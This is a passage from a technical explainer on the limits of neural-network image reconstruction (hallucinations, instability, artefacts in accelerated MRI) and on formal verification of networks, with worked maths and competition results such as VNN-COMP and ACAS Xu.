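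Software has to fill these gaps with assumptions about what images look like. A classical method called sparse regularisation looks for an image that fits the data and can be described simply, such as one with few edges. A neural network learns its assumptions from examples of full images and their reduced data. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; later revised for *SIAM Review*) reports that networks have become more accurate than all traditional methods, but that traditional methods tuned with machine learning can match networks at moderate accelerations.

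A problem with two unknowns and one measurement shows the difficulty:

$$y=x_1+0.01\,x_2.$$

The objects $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the measurements 0 and 0.01. A method that recovers both exactly must change its answer by 1 when the measurement changes by 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100. If the noise can be as large as 0.005, both objects can give the measurement 0.005. Any answer is then at least 0.5 away from one of the objects, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.5.

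A Lipschitz constant of 100 is harmless if the noise is small enough. Noise of at most 0.0001, for example, adds an error of at most 0.01. An engineer therefore has to compare the Lipschitz constant of a reconstruction method with the noise of the actual scanner.

### Two images with similar data

Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict. A method that reconstructs two images $x$ and $x'$ with an error of at most $\delta$ each needs a Lipschitz constant of at least $(\|x-x'\|-2\delta)/\|A(x-x')\|$, which has the same form as the minimum for an accurate distance estimator. In the two-variable example, allowing an error of 0.25 on each object lowers the minimum from 100 to 50. As the data from the two images become more alike, the minimum grows without limit, and if the data are identical, no method can recover both images.

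Ordinary training can lead to this conflict because it rewards a small error on every training image. If two of those images differ mainly by something in or near the null space, lowering the error on both makes the network's output more sensitive to small changes in the data. But the theorem applies only when such a pair exists. If all realistic images that look different also have clearly different data, a method can be both accurate and stable.

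Perfect accuracy on the training images can also raise the worst-case error. The objects $(0,0)$ and $(-0.01,1)$ both give a measurement of 0. Returning their midpoint gives the smallest worst-case error, 0.5. A method trained only on $(0,0)$ will return that object perfectly but be wrong by 1 on the other. Gottschling and colleagues prove that there are sets of images for which every Lipschitz method with a small enough training error has a larger worst-case error than the best achievable.

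They also prove that harmful perturbations of the data fill whole regions, so random noise can produce one. The probability may be tiny, as it was for the aligned pixel changes that random tests practically never find, but they prove that failure is likely when the noise has a small average shift in a harmful direction. In an experiment on AUTOMAP, an MRI network, they calculated this shift from the worst noise for one image, and the shifted noise ruined the reconstruction of a different image. Another network, DeepMRI-net, removed a feature from a scan under random noise with no shift. A radiologist would notice AUTOMAP's artefacts, which looked nothing like anatomy, but could easily overlook a missing feature.

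### False detail from a stable method

In image reconstruction, a hallucination is a realistic-looking detail that is absent from the object. Making a method stable does not prevent this. Let $d$ be a detail that barely affects the data, so that $\|Ad\|\le\delta$, and suppose a method with Lipschitz constant $L$ reconstructs the image $x+d$ with an error of at most $\delta$. Gottschling and colleagues prove that for noise of size up to $\delta$,

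$$\|\Psi(Ax+e)-(x+d)\|\le(1+2L)\,\delta.$$

The method therefore adds the detail to an image that doesn't contain it. The proof is that the data from $x$ and from $x+d$ differ by at most $2\delta$ with noise included, so the two outputs differ by at most $2L\delta$.

In the two-variable example, suppose a method with a constant of only 1 recovers $(0,1)$ to within 0.01. If the data instead come from $(0,0)$, with noise of up to 0.01, the method returns an answer within 0.03 of $(0,1)$. This answer is wrong by almost 1, although it hardly changes with the noise.

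To test this, the researchers pasted a thumb and a Mickey Mouse into a brain scan and trained a network to reconstruct the altered scan from 20% of its Fourier coefficients. They had designed the Mickey Mouse to lie in the null space, while the thumb had a large effect on the data. When the network reconstructed the original scan, it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a similar test with computed tomography, which reconstructs an image from X-rays taken at several angles, a network added the letters "SIAM" to a clean scan.

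In these experiments, researchers planted the details on purpose. For ordinary training, Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method with a small error on a finite training set will hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many larger sets of images that contain the training set. But if a developer knows which images can occur, an algorithm can compute a network with a small error on all of them. The theorem does not show whether real brain scans form a set on which the method hallucinates, so an engineer needs a way to check.

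### Measuring the unavoidable error

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check. For given data $y$, the feasible set contains all the realistic images that could have produced $y$ with noise below a limit $\epsilon$. Its diameter is the largest distance between two of its members. Any image a method returns differs from some image in the set by at least half the diameter. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible data, and half of it is a lower bound on every method's worst-case error. If $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are the only possible objects and the noise can reach 0.005, the kernel size is 1 and the bound is 0.5.

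The abstract describes the bound as depending only on the forward model (the measurement process), but an engineer also needs the noise limit and the set of realistic images to compute it. An engineer who uses a finite collection of images may underestimate the diameter but can't overestimate it, so a large value proves there is a problem, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

The theory also gives limits on the false detail a consistent method can produce. A method is consistent if its reconstruction, put back through the measurement process, matches the data to within the noise limit $\epsilon$. Such a method can only add or remove a detail that changes the data by at most $2\epsilon$, because the true image and the reconstruction both match the same data to within $\epsilon$. If the method also returns only realistic images, the detail can be no larger than the diameter of the feasible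 set.

Iagaru and colleagues give an exact condition for when such a method wrongly transfers the detail $d$ to $x$. This happens if and only if the method is too accurate on $x+d$ when noise makes data from $x+d$ look like data from $x$. Too accurate means that it reproduces $x+d$ perfectly for at least one such noise value, and with an error of at most half the size of $d$ for all the others under consideration. An engineer can test this condition on known images, without the true image behind a new scan.

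If the feasible set contains several images and a method always returns one realistic, consistent image, some false detail is unavoidable because that image can't match them all. A method can avoid this by returning an unrealistic, blurred compromise or by returning several candidates. Collecting more data can shrink the feasible set.

In the first of the paper's three experiments, networks enlarged images of handwritten digits from 12 by 12 pixels to 28 by 28. The researchers trained the same type of network with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. The closest pairs of small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the noise could make different digits indistinguishable. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test digits and handled the three missing digits well. Hallucinations appeared at a noise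 level of 0.3 and were more frequent and more serious at 0.6. In one case, the network turned a 4 into a 9. When the researchers shrank that false 9 and added noise to it 50 times, every reconstruction was closer to the 9 than to the 4.

The MRI experiment used more than 16,500 brain slices, an eightfold acceleration and a standard network called a U-Net. A search found no two slices with data similar enough for noise to explain the difference, so the automatic method could not produce a bound. The researchers then took details from one scan, kept only the part in the null space, which does not affect the data, and pasted it into another scan. A small cyst still looked realistic, and the U-Net's reconstruction left it out. Adding noise to the data ten times changed the output in that region by only about a hundredth of its distance from the image with the cyst, so the omission was very stable.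 A larger mass changed visibly when the researchers removed the part that affects the data, so a consistent method could not have invented the original mass.

To measure this, the researchers replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, in 2,000 brain scans and kept the 1,686 image pairs that passed their checks. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on each pair was usually more than half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. The bound is therefore informative for this network, although the pairs show only what can happen to one part of the brain.

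In the third experiment, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, sharpened satellite pictures from 10 m per pixel to 2.5 m. The data set had only 179 pairs of pictures, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 small patches, and the search for look-alikes then succeeded. The model's errors came close to the lower bound because it tended to return a blur near the middle of the feasible set. The test also showed which details could be recovered from the coarse picture. It contained enough information to confirm the presence of a group of houses, but not to determine whether some buildings were in good repair.

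### New artefacts in clinical scans

Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, which compared standard scans with accelerated ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, and equal to or better than the standard in 95.7%. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and anatomy was less clear in regions such as the hippocampus and the brainstem.

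In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans of the same patients, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions.

An artefact need not look like anatomy, so the 84.8% is not a rate of false lesions. The study changed both how the scanner collected data and how software reconstructed the image, so the network may not have caused every artefact. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* isolates the effect of the software by applying conventional and Deep Resolve reconstruction to the same raw breast scans. The network's images had significantly less noise relative to the signal, and structures stood out more clearly. The two studies are compatible, because an image can look better overall and still contain a false detail.

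### Why tests of stability disagreed

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks and found that tiny changes to the data could cause severe artefacts, that small structures could vanish, and that collecting more data could make the image worse. Genzel, Macdonald and März reported nearly the opposite in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* (2022). In tests that included real MRI data, their networks withstood worst-case noise about as well as total-variation minimisation, a classical method with proven stability.

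Noise during training explains much of the difference. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the training data, and found that networks trained without it were much less stable. The two-variable example shows why. Suppose $x_1$ is always 0, $x_2$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a method estimates $x_2$ as $gy$. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the mean squared error is

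$$(1-0.01g)^2+g^2s^2.$$

Training without noise gives $g=100$. With $s=0.01$, the best value is $g=50$, which halves the Lipschitz constant and cuts the error under that noise from 1 to 0.5. But the method then returns 0.5 for a noiseless measurement of $x_2=1$. With $s=0.001$, the best $g$ is 99, so training with too little noise hardly improves stability.

The tests also differed. Antun and colleagues searched for changes that harmed a network, then gave the same altered data to a classical method. This gave the classical method an advantage, because the changes were designed to harm the network. Genzel and colleagues searched for the worst noise for each method separately. This comparison is fairer, since noise that can ruin every method's result points to a poorly conditioned problem. Gottschling and colleagues conclude from the later tests that both kinds of method are vulnerable to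 worst-case noise and unfamiliar images, although some versions of sparse regularisation appear to be robust.

Neither result shows whether a network invents or omits details. Both searches were for noise that causes a large change in output, but the missing cyst involved almost no change in output. Iagaru and colleagues point out that training with noise does not protect against such errors, and their theorem implies that too much stability makes these errors certain. An engineer should therefore test for instability and false detail separately.

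### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Bastounis and colleagues' second theorem described good networks that no algorithm can reliably compute. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved a similar result for inverse problems in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). For any whole number $K$ above 2, they construct well-conditioned problems for which networks correct to $K$ digits exist, but no algorithm can compute one with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need. For $K-2$ digits, a small number of training examples is enough.

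The difficulty comes from rounding. Suppose we want the $x$ with the smallest $|x_1|+|x_2|$ that satisfies $ax_1+bx_2=y$, where $a$ and $b$ are close to 1. If $a$ is larger, the answer is $(y/a,0)$, and if $b$ is larger, it is $(0,y/b)$. Each formula is stable and easy for a network to represent. But a computer reads $a$ and $b$ to a finite number of digits, and if those digits agree, it can't determine which formula is right. For $y=1$, the two answers are about 1.4 apart, so any answer it returns may be wrong by about 0.7. Reading more digits doesn't help if those agree too.

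This is a limit on computation, since knowing $a$ and $b$ exactly would remove it. The theorem concerns specially constructed problems and doesn't show that MRI is one of them. TheScienceBreaker's *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, a short account of the work, stresses that the answer depends on the accuracy required and that suitable algorithms do exist in specific cases. Colbrook and colleagues built one kind, FIRENETs, and proved that they are both accurate and stable. The proofs require, roughly, that any two images with simple descriptions produce clearly different data if they look different.

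### Limits of the data and limits of the training

When a reconstruction is wrong, an engineer can often find out whether a better method would have helped. The first step is to simulate measuring the reconstructed image and compare the result with the actual data. If they differ by more than the noise, the image is inconsistent with the data and the method is at fault. The method is also at fault if the image fits the data but looks unlike any real scan. Better training may correct both kinds of error, for example by including realistic noise or, as Gottschling and colleagues mention, several sampling patterns.

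If a wrong reconstruction and the true image are both realistic and both fit the data, no method can guarantee the right answer from those data alone. This limit applies to both neural networks and classical methods, and more training examples of the same kind won't remove it. Training still affects which image the method returns. If small cysts are rare and a scan can't reveal them, a network achieves the lowest error rate by always leaving them out.

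To lower this limit, the hospital has to measure more, for example by accelerating the scan less or adding another sequence. The extra scans of the two patients with false marks provided such additional measurements. *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use* (Haller and Hedderich, 2025) notes that it is still unclear how much acceleration is clinically useful. The useful amount probably differs between diagnoses, because a scan that shows a large mass reliably may contain almost no information about a small cyst.

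## What can be proved about a network's response to a whole range of inputs?

An engineer can test a network on a million inputs and still not know how it behaves on the inputs in between. Verification tools try to prove a property for every input in a set. A verification problem consists of a set $X$ of inputs, a network $f$ and a property that the output should have. For a distance estimator, $X$ might contain every picture within a small distance of one photograph, and the property might be that the estimate stays between 2,900 m and 3,100 m. A tool can prove the property, refute it by finding a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output violates it), or run out of time.

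### Intervals and splitting

Interval propagation calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. If each input to a linear layer $Wx+b$ lies within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$, the outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. To pass an interval through a ReLU, the program applies the ReLU to both ends. The calculation takes only a little longer than running the network normally.

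The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$. An engineer might want to prove that its output is at most 1.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, because $|x|$ never exceeds 1 on this range, but an upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although their outputs can never both be positive.

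Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first ReLU always returns 0 and the second returns a value between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 1. The same bound holds for the other half, which proves the property for the whole range.

A branch-and-bound program bounds a network's output over a set of inputs, splits the set if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. It drops a part once the bound proves that the property holds there, and it stops if it finds a counterexample.

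Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture gives $2^{3072}$. For image networks, the tools usually split on neurons instead, treating the case where a particular ReLU is on separately from the case where it is off. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear in that case and easy to check.

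### Linear relaxations

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

In the $|x|$ network, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. When we add them, $x$ cancels, so the output is at most 1. This proves the property without any splitting, because the lines express each neuron's upper bound in terms of $x$.

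The lower bound depends on the slopes. With the same $\alpha$ for both neurons, the lower lines add up to 0, which is the exact minimum. With slopes of 1 and 0, they add up to $x$, which can be as low as −1. The tool α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs still accumulate, so the tool also uses branch and bound.

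A verification method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or refutes the property. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete, as the $|x|$ example shows. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because these networks have finitely many on-off patterns.

A complete verifier can take a very long time to run. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes verification as NP-complete and slow. It is NP-complete partly because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula, with each input between 0 and 1 standing for a variable. The expression $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so requiring it to be zero for every input forces each variable to be false or true. A few more ReLUs can evaluate the formula. A tool that could quickly decide every such verification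 problem could also quickly decide whether any given logical formula has a solution, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

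In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One property says that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. The checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

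Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools decided all 186 of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each, proving 139 and refuting 47.

Most of the refuted cases concern the requirement that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that violates it may order an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance but not necessarily a danger. An engineer therefore has to judge each counterexample and can't treat the 47 as a count of hazards.

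These proofs are much stronger than tests because they cover every value in continuous ranges of distance, angle and speed. But ten properties are not a full specification, so a network that satisfies all of them can still give bad advice in situations they don't cover. A proof that one advisory is acceptable also doesn't show that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, because separation depends on feedback between the network and the aircraft.

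The engineer also has to state the input set correctly. An example in the MathWorks documentation checks the sixth property with α,β-CROWN. It first rescales the network's weights and inputs, because different versions of the ACAS Xu networks use different scales. Without that step, the tool could produce a valid proof about the wrong flight conditions.

### A certificate from the margin

If a classifier has a known Lipschitz constant, it can have a certificate without any search. Let $s(x)$ be its list of scores, and suppose $s$ has constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm. Let $a$ be the class with the highest score, $b$ any other class, and $m=s_a(x)-s_b(x)$ the margin between them. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the margin changes by

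$$\big|(s_a-s_b)(x')-(s_a-s_b)(x)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|s(x')-s(x)\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the other score rises by the same amount. The margin can't reach zero until the input has moved by at least

$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ scores its top answer above the runner-up by a margin $m$, it gives the same answer for every input closer than $R = m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ to the original. For a network with $L=1$, certifying changes of length 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, and certifying changes of length 1 requires a margin of 1.41.

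This certificate requires only one run of the network, so a system can compute it for every picture it processes. But a looser bound on $L$ gives a smaller certified radius. If the true constant is 1 but the engineer can prove only that it is at most 1,024, the certified radius is 1,024 times smaller than it could be.

The certified radius also depends on whether it is computed from the raw scores or from the probabilities that softmax turns them into. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. If the top raw score leads by 10, the certified radius is $7.1/L$. After softmax, the Lipschitz constant is at most $L/2$, but the margin can't exceed 1, so the certified radius is at most $1.4/L$. Engineers should therefore use the raw scores in this case.

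### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier without knowledge of its Lipschitz constant or internal structure. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a new, smoothed classifier. When the noise is Gaussian, the smoothed classifier's class probabilities have derivatives of every order, even though the original classifier's answer jumps from one class to another.

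A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and run the network. Repeat this about 100 times and note the most common class, $A$.
2. Run the network on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often it returns $A$.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit $p$ on the true probability of $A$, using a method that gives too high a limit at most once in 1,000 times.
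4. If $p$ is above 1/2, return $A$ with the radius below. Otherwise, return no answer.

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies give $A$, then $p$ is about 0.989 and $R$ is about $2.3\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.57.

The formula comes from the worst case, which is the classifier that loses its majority after the smallest change to the input. Among all classifiers that return $A$ with probability $p$ at $x$, this is one that returns $A$ on one side of a flat boundary and another class on the other side. The boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$ to give probability $p$. If the input moves straight towards the boundary, the probability of $A$ falls to 1/2 when the input reaches it. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps its majority for at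 least that distance.

Because the certificate relies on a sample, it has a failure probability, which is the chance that it overstates the radius. In this example, that chance is at most 1 in 1,000. Making it much smaller reduces the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is $3.8\sigma$ for a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ and $3.5\sigma$ for $10^{-9}$. The failure probability does not include the chance that class $A$ is wrong.

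Computing time is a bigger problem. Certifying one picture takes 100,000 network runs, or 100 seconds on a computer that processes 1,000 pictures per second. Certifying every picture from a camera that takes ten per second would require a million runs per second. With only 1,000 copies per picture, the radius can't exceed $2.5\sigma$, even if the network classifies every copy the same way. The system must also use the smoothed classifier in service, because the certificate doesn't apply to the original network.

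The guarantee is weak when every pixel can change. A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture has a Euclidean length of 12.2. Certifying it with 100,000 copies would require a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Mohapatra and colleagues cite several proofs that, for standard smoothing methods to keep accuracy high, the certifiable change per pixel must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. They avoid the assumptions of those proofs by also estimating the slope of the smoothed probability. This enlarges the certified region, particularly when $p$ is low, but their gains for general Euclidean changes were small.

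### What the tools can decide

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which had seven tools and 25 sets of problems, called benchmarks. A tool received 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore raised a tool's expected score only if it had a better than 94% chance of being right. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

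On the 16 benchmarks in the main ranking, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT scored 1,430, PyRAT 1,228, CORA 987, NNV 796, nnenum 740 and SobolBox 593. The table shows the share of problems that α,β-CROWN decided on some of the 25 benchmarks.

| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
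| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| Convolutional network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 problems, and some allow just one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but attention is hard to bound. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks also exclude problems that a simple method could solve, so the percentages understate how often the tool would succeed on ordinary pictures.

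Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more neurons whose state is uncertain. In 2025, the verification tool α,β-CROWN decided 78% of these problems, and the next best tool decided 35%.

Results improved in 2026, when the competition had 30 benchmarks and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main ranking. The share of problems it decided on the CIFAR-100 benchmark rose to 80%. Vibecheck came a close second, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

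A 2026 benchmark gives a better idea of results on ordinary pictures. It used α,β-CROWN to check six classifiers trained to be easy to verify, on 10,000 test pictures each, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. The tool failed to decide only 5% of cases. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 66.0% the tool proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value could alter the correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

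By comparison, the leading network on RobustBench scored 93.7% on unaltered pictures and 73.7% under attack at 8/255, although the 73.7% is an upper limit and the proved 35.5% is a minimum. Engineers who require proof currently have to accept a much less accurate image classifier.

### Neighbourhoods of chosen pictures

Most image benchmarks test whether a classifier's answer stays the same near a chosen picture. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces this interest in robustness to a paper on adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues. Proofs for 200 test pictures cover only the neighbourhoods of those pictures, and the next picture from a camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Like any test result, the proportion of test pictures with a proof is only a statistical estimate of the proportion among new pictures.

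When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover its whole operating range. In the competition's cersyve benchmark, the inputs are the two to six numbers that describe the state of a controlled system. The properties must hold for every state in a given range, and the network includes a model of how the system moves. In both years, α,β-CROWN proved the property in six of the 12 problems and refuted it in the other six. Researchers use similar proofs to check functions that show a controller is stable.

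Such proofs become harder as the number of inputs grows, but many useful networks have few inputs. When engineers can give a network either a camera image or a few measurements, the difficulty of proof is a strong argument for the measurements.

### Fog and camera movement

Pixel distance is a poor way to describe fog or dirt. Light fog, modelled by blending 20% pale grey into the image, can change a black pixel by about 41/255. A set that allows every pixel to change independently by that much contains the foggy image, but it also contains many adversarial patterns. A verification tool would probably refute robustness on that set, and the engineer still wouldn't know whether the network handles fog correctly.

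It is better to describe the fog itself. Let $x_0$ be the clear picture, 0.8 the grey value and $t$ the density of the fog:

$$x(t)=(1-t)\,x_0+0.8\,t,\qquad 0\le t\le0.2.$$

This is a linear function of $t$, so an engineer can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer and verify the two together. The combined network has one input, $t$, instead of 150,528, and the range of $t$ is easy to split into a thousand parts. For a ReLU network, the output is also piecewise linear in $t$. The same method works for changes in brightness and contrast. For a dirty lens, the inputs could be the position, size and darkness of a spot, but the picture would not be a linear function of them.

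Camera movement is harder. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. Theau and Ducoffe's search for landing errors allowed up to 10° of camera roll, which is 40,000 times as large. MetaRoom uses the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, and lets all pixels vary independently between those limits. The resulting set of images therefore includes many that the moving camera could never take. In 2025, several tools decided at least 99% of these problems, but an aircraft needs guarantees for much larger movements.

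Another method uses a second network to generate the pictures. In one benchmark for aircraft taxiing, a generator produces a picture of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways offset, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. A controller network then steers from that picture. The two networks are verified together, so the problem has only those four inputs, and six tools decided all 60 cases in 2025. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so if it never produces a particular kind of shadow, they don't show how the controller will react to one.

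### Properties that nobody can write down

A verification tool needs a formal property to check, and nobody can define "there is a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values. Benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from a picture with a known answer. In the object-detection benchmark, for example, at least one predicted box must still identify the same object after the pixels change. Such a proof can show that a detector keeps finding a pedestrian it has already found, but not that it finds every pedestrian.

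Text has the same difficulty. The safeNLP benchmark tests two small classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its proposers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted the versions to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The classifier must give the same answer throughout the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples to the other 647. A counterexample may be harmless, because the box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and a proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

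Some tasks have precise requirements. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark for networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. Some of its properties require monotonicity, and others require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges. In another benchmark, a network outputs proposed settings for an electricity grid. Added layers calculate how far the settings violate physical laws, such as the balance of power at each junction, and equipment limits. The property requires the violation to stay below a threshold. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this property in 58 of 69 cases and refuted it in five.

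The standard format for stating properties was also a limitation, because until 2026 it couldn't express comparisons between two runs of a network, which a general monotonicity property requires. The new version can, and Ladner and colleagues list 50 ACAS Xu monotonicity problems that use it.

### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

Many tools prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. Suppose one layer adds 256 to its input and the next subtracts 256. In exact arithmetic, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, which meets a requirement that the output be at least 0.5. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so the output is 0 and the requirement is not met.

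In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one computer but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of one in a million. The difference was large for NNV, which can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their answers must conflict on at least 19 problems. NNV came first on that benchmark under the strict rule, but with the tolerance the organisers counted 19 of its proofs as wrong, and it came last.

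Verification tools usually account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed interval always contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound in this sense for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The calculation must also allow for the order in which the deployed hardware adds numbers. An engineer can get much of the same protection by proving a stricter property. If rounding can change a distance estimate by at most 0.1 m, a proof in exact arithmetic that the error is below 49 m also establishes that it is below 50 m in service.

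Software verification tools can also check the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 C programs to measure how well they do this. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks, and the correct verdict for each is known.

Verification tools can also have bugs or use unsound shortcuts. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team supplied 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developers do not claim that it is sound. With the small tolerance, the organisers counted 403 of its 1,031 answers on safeNLP as wrong. In the main ranking for 2026, they recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, one from α,β-CROWN, and none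 from PyRAT or Vibecheck.

Engineers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can check a claimed proof only if the tool records its steps. A separate, much simpler program can then check those steps. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for proofs from the tool Marabou. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs from every tool. For a safety case, this would matter more than deciding a few more problems, and engineers could use a fast tool without having to trust its code, whether people or AI wrote it.

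## How low a failure rate can data establish?

When nobody can write down the property to prove, engineers have to run the model and count its failures. Suppose a model fails on each independent trial with probability $p$. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. If $p$ were above $3/n$, this chance would be below 5%, because $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

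$$p\le\frac3n.$$

By this rule of three, 300 landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100. One failure in the $n$ trials raises the bound to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft. Taking more pictures per hour doesn't help much, because a camera taking ten a second produces 36,000 pictures an hour but far fewer independent trials.

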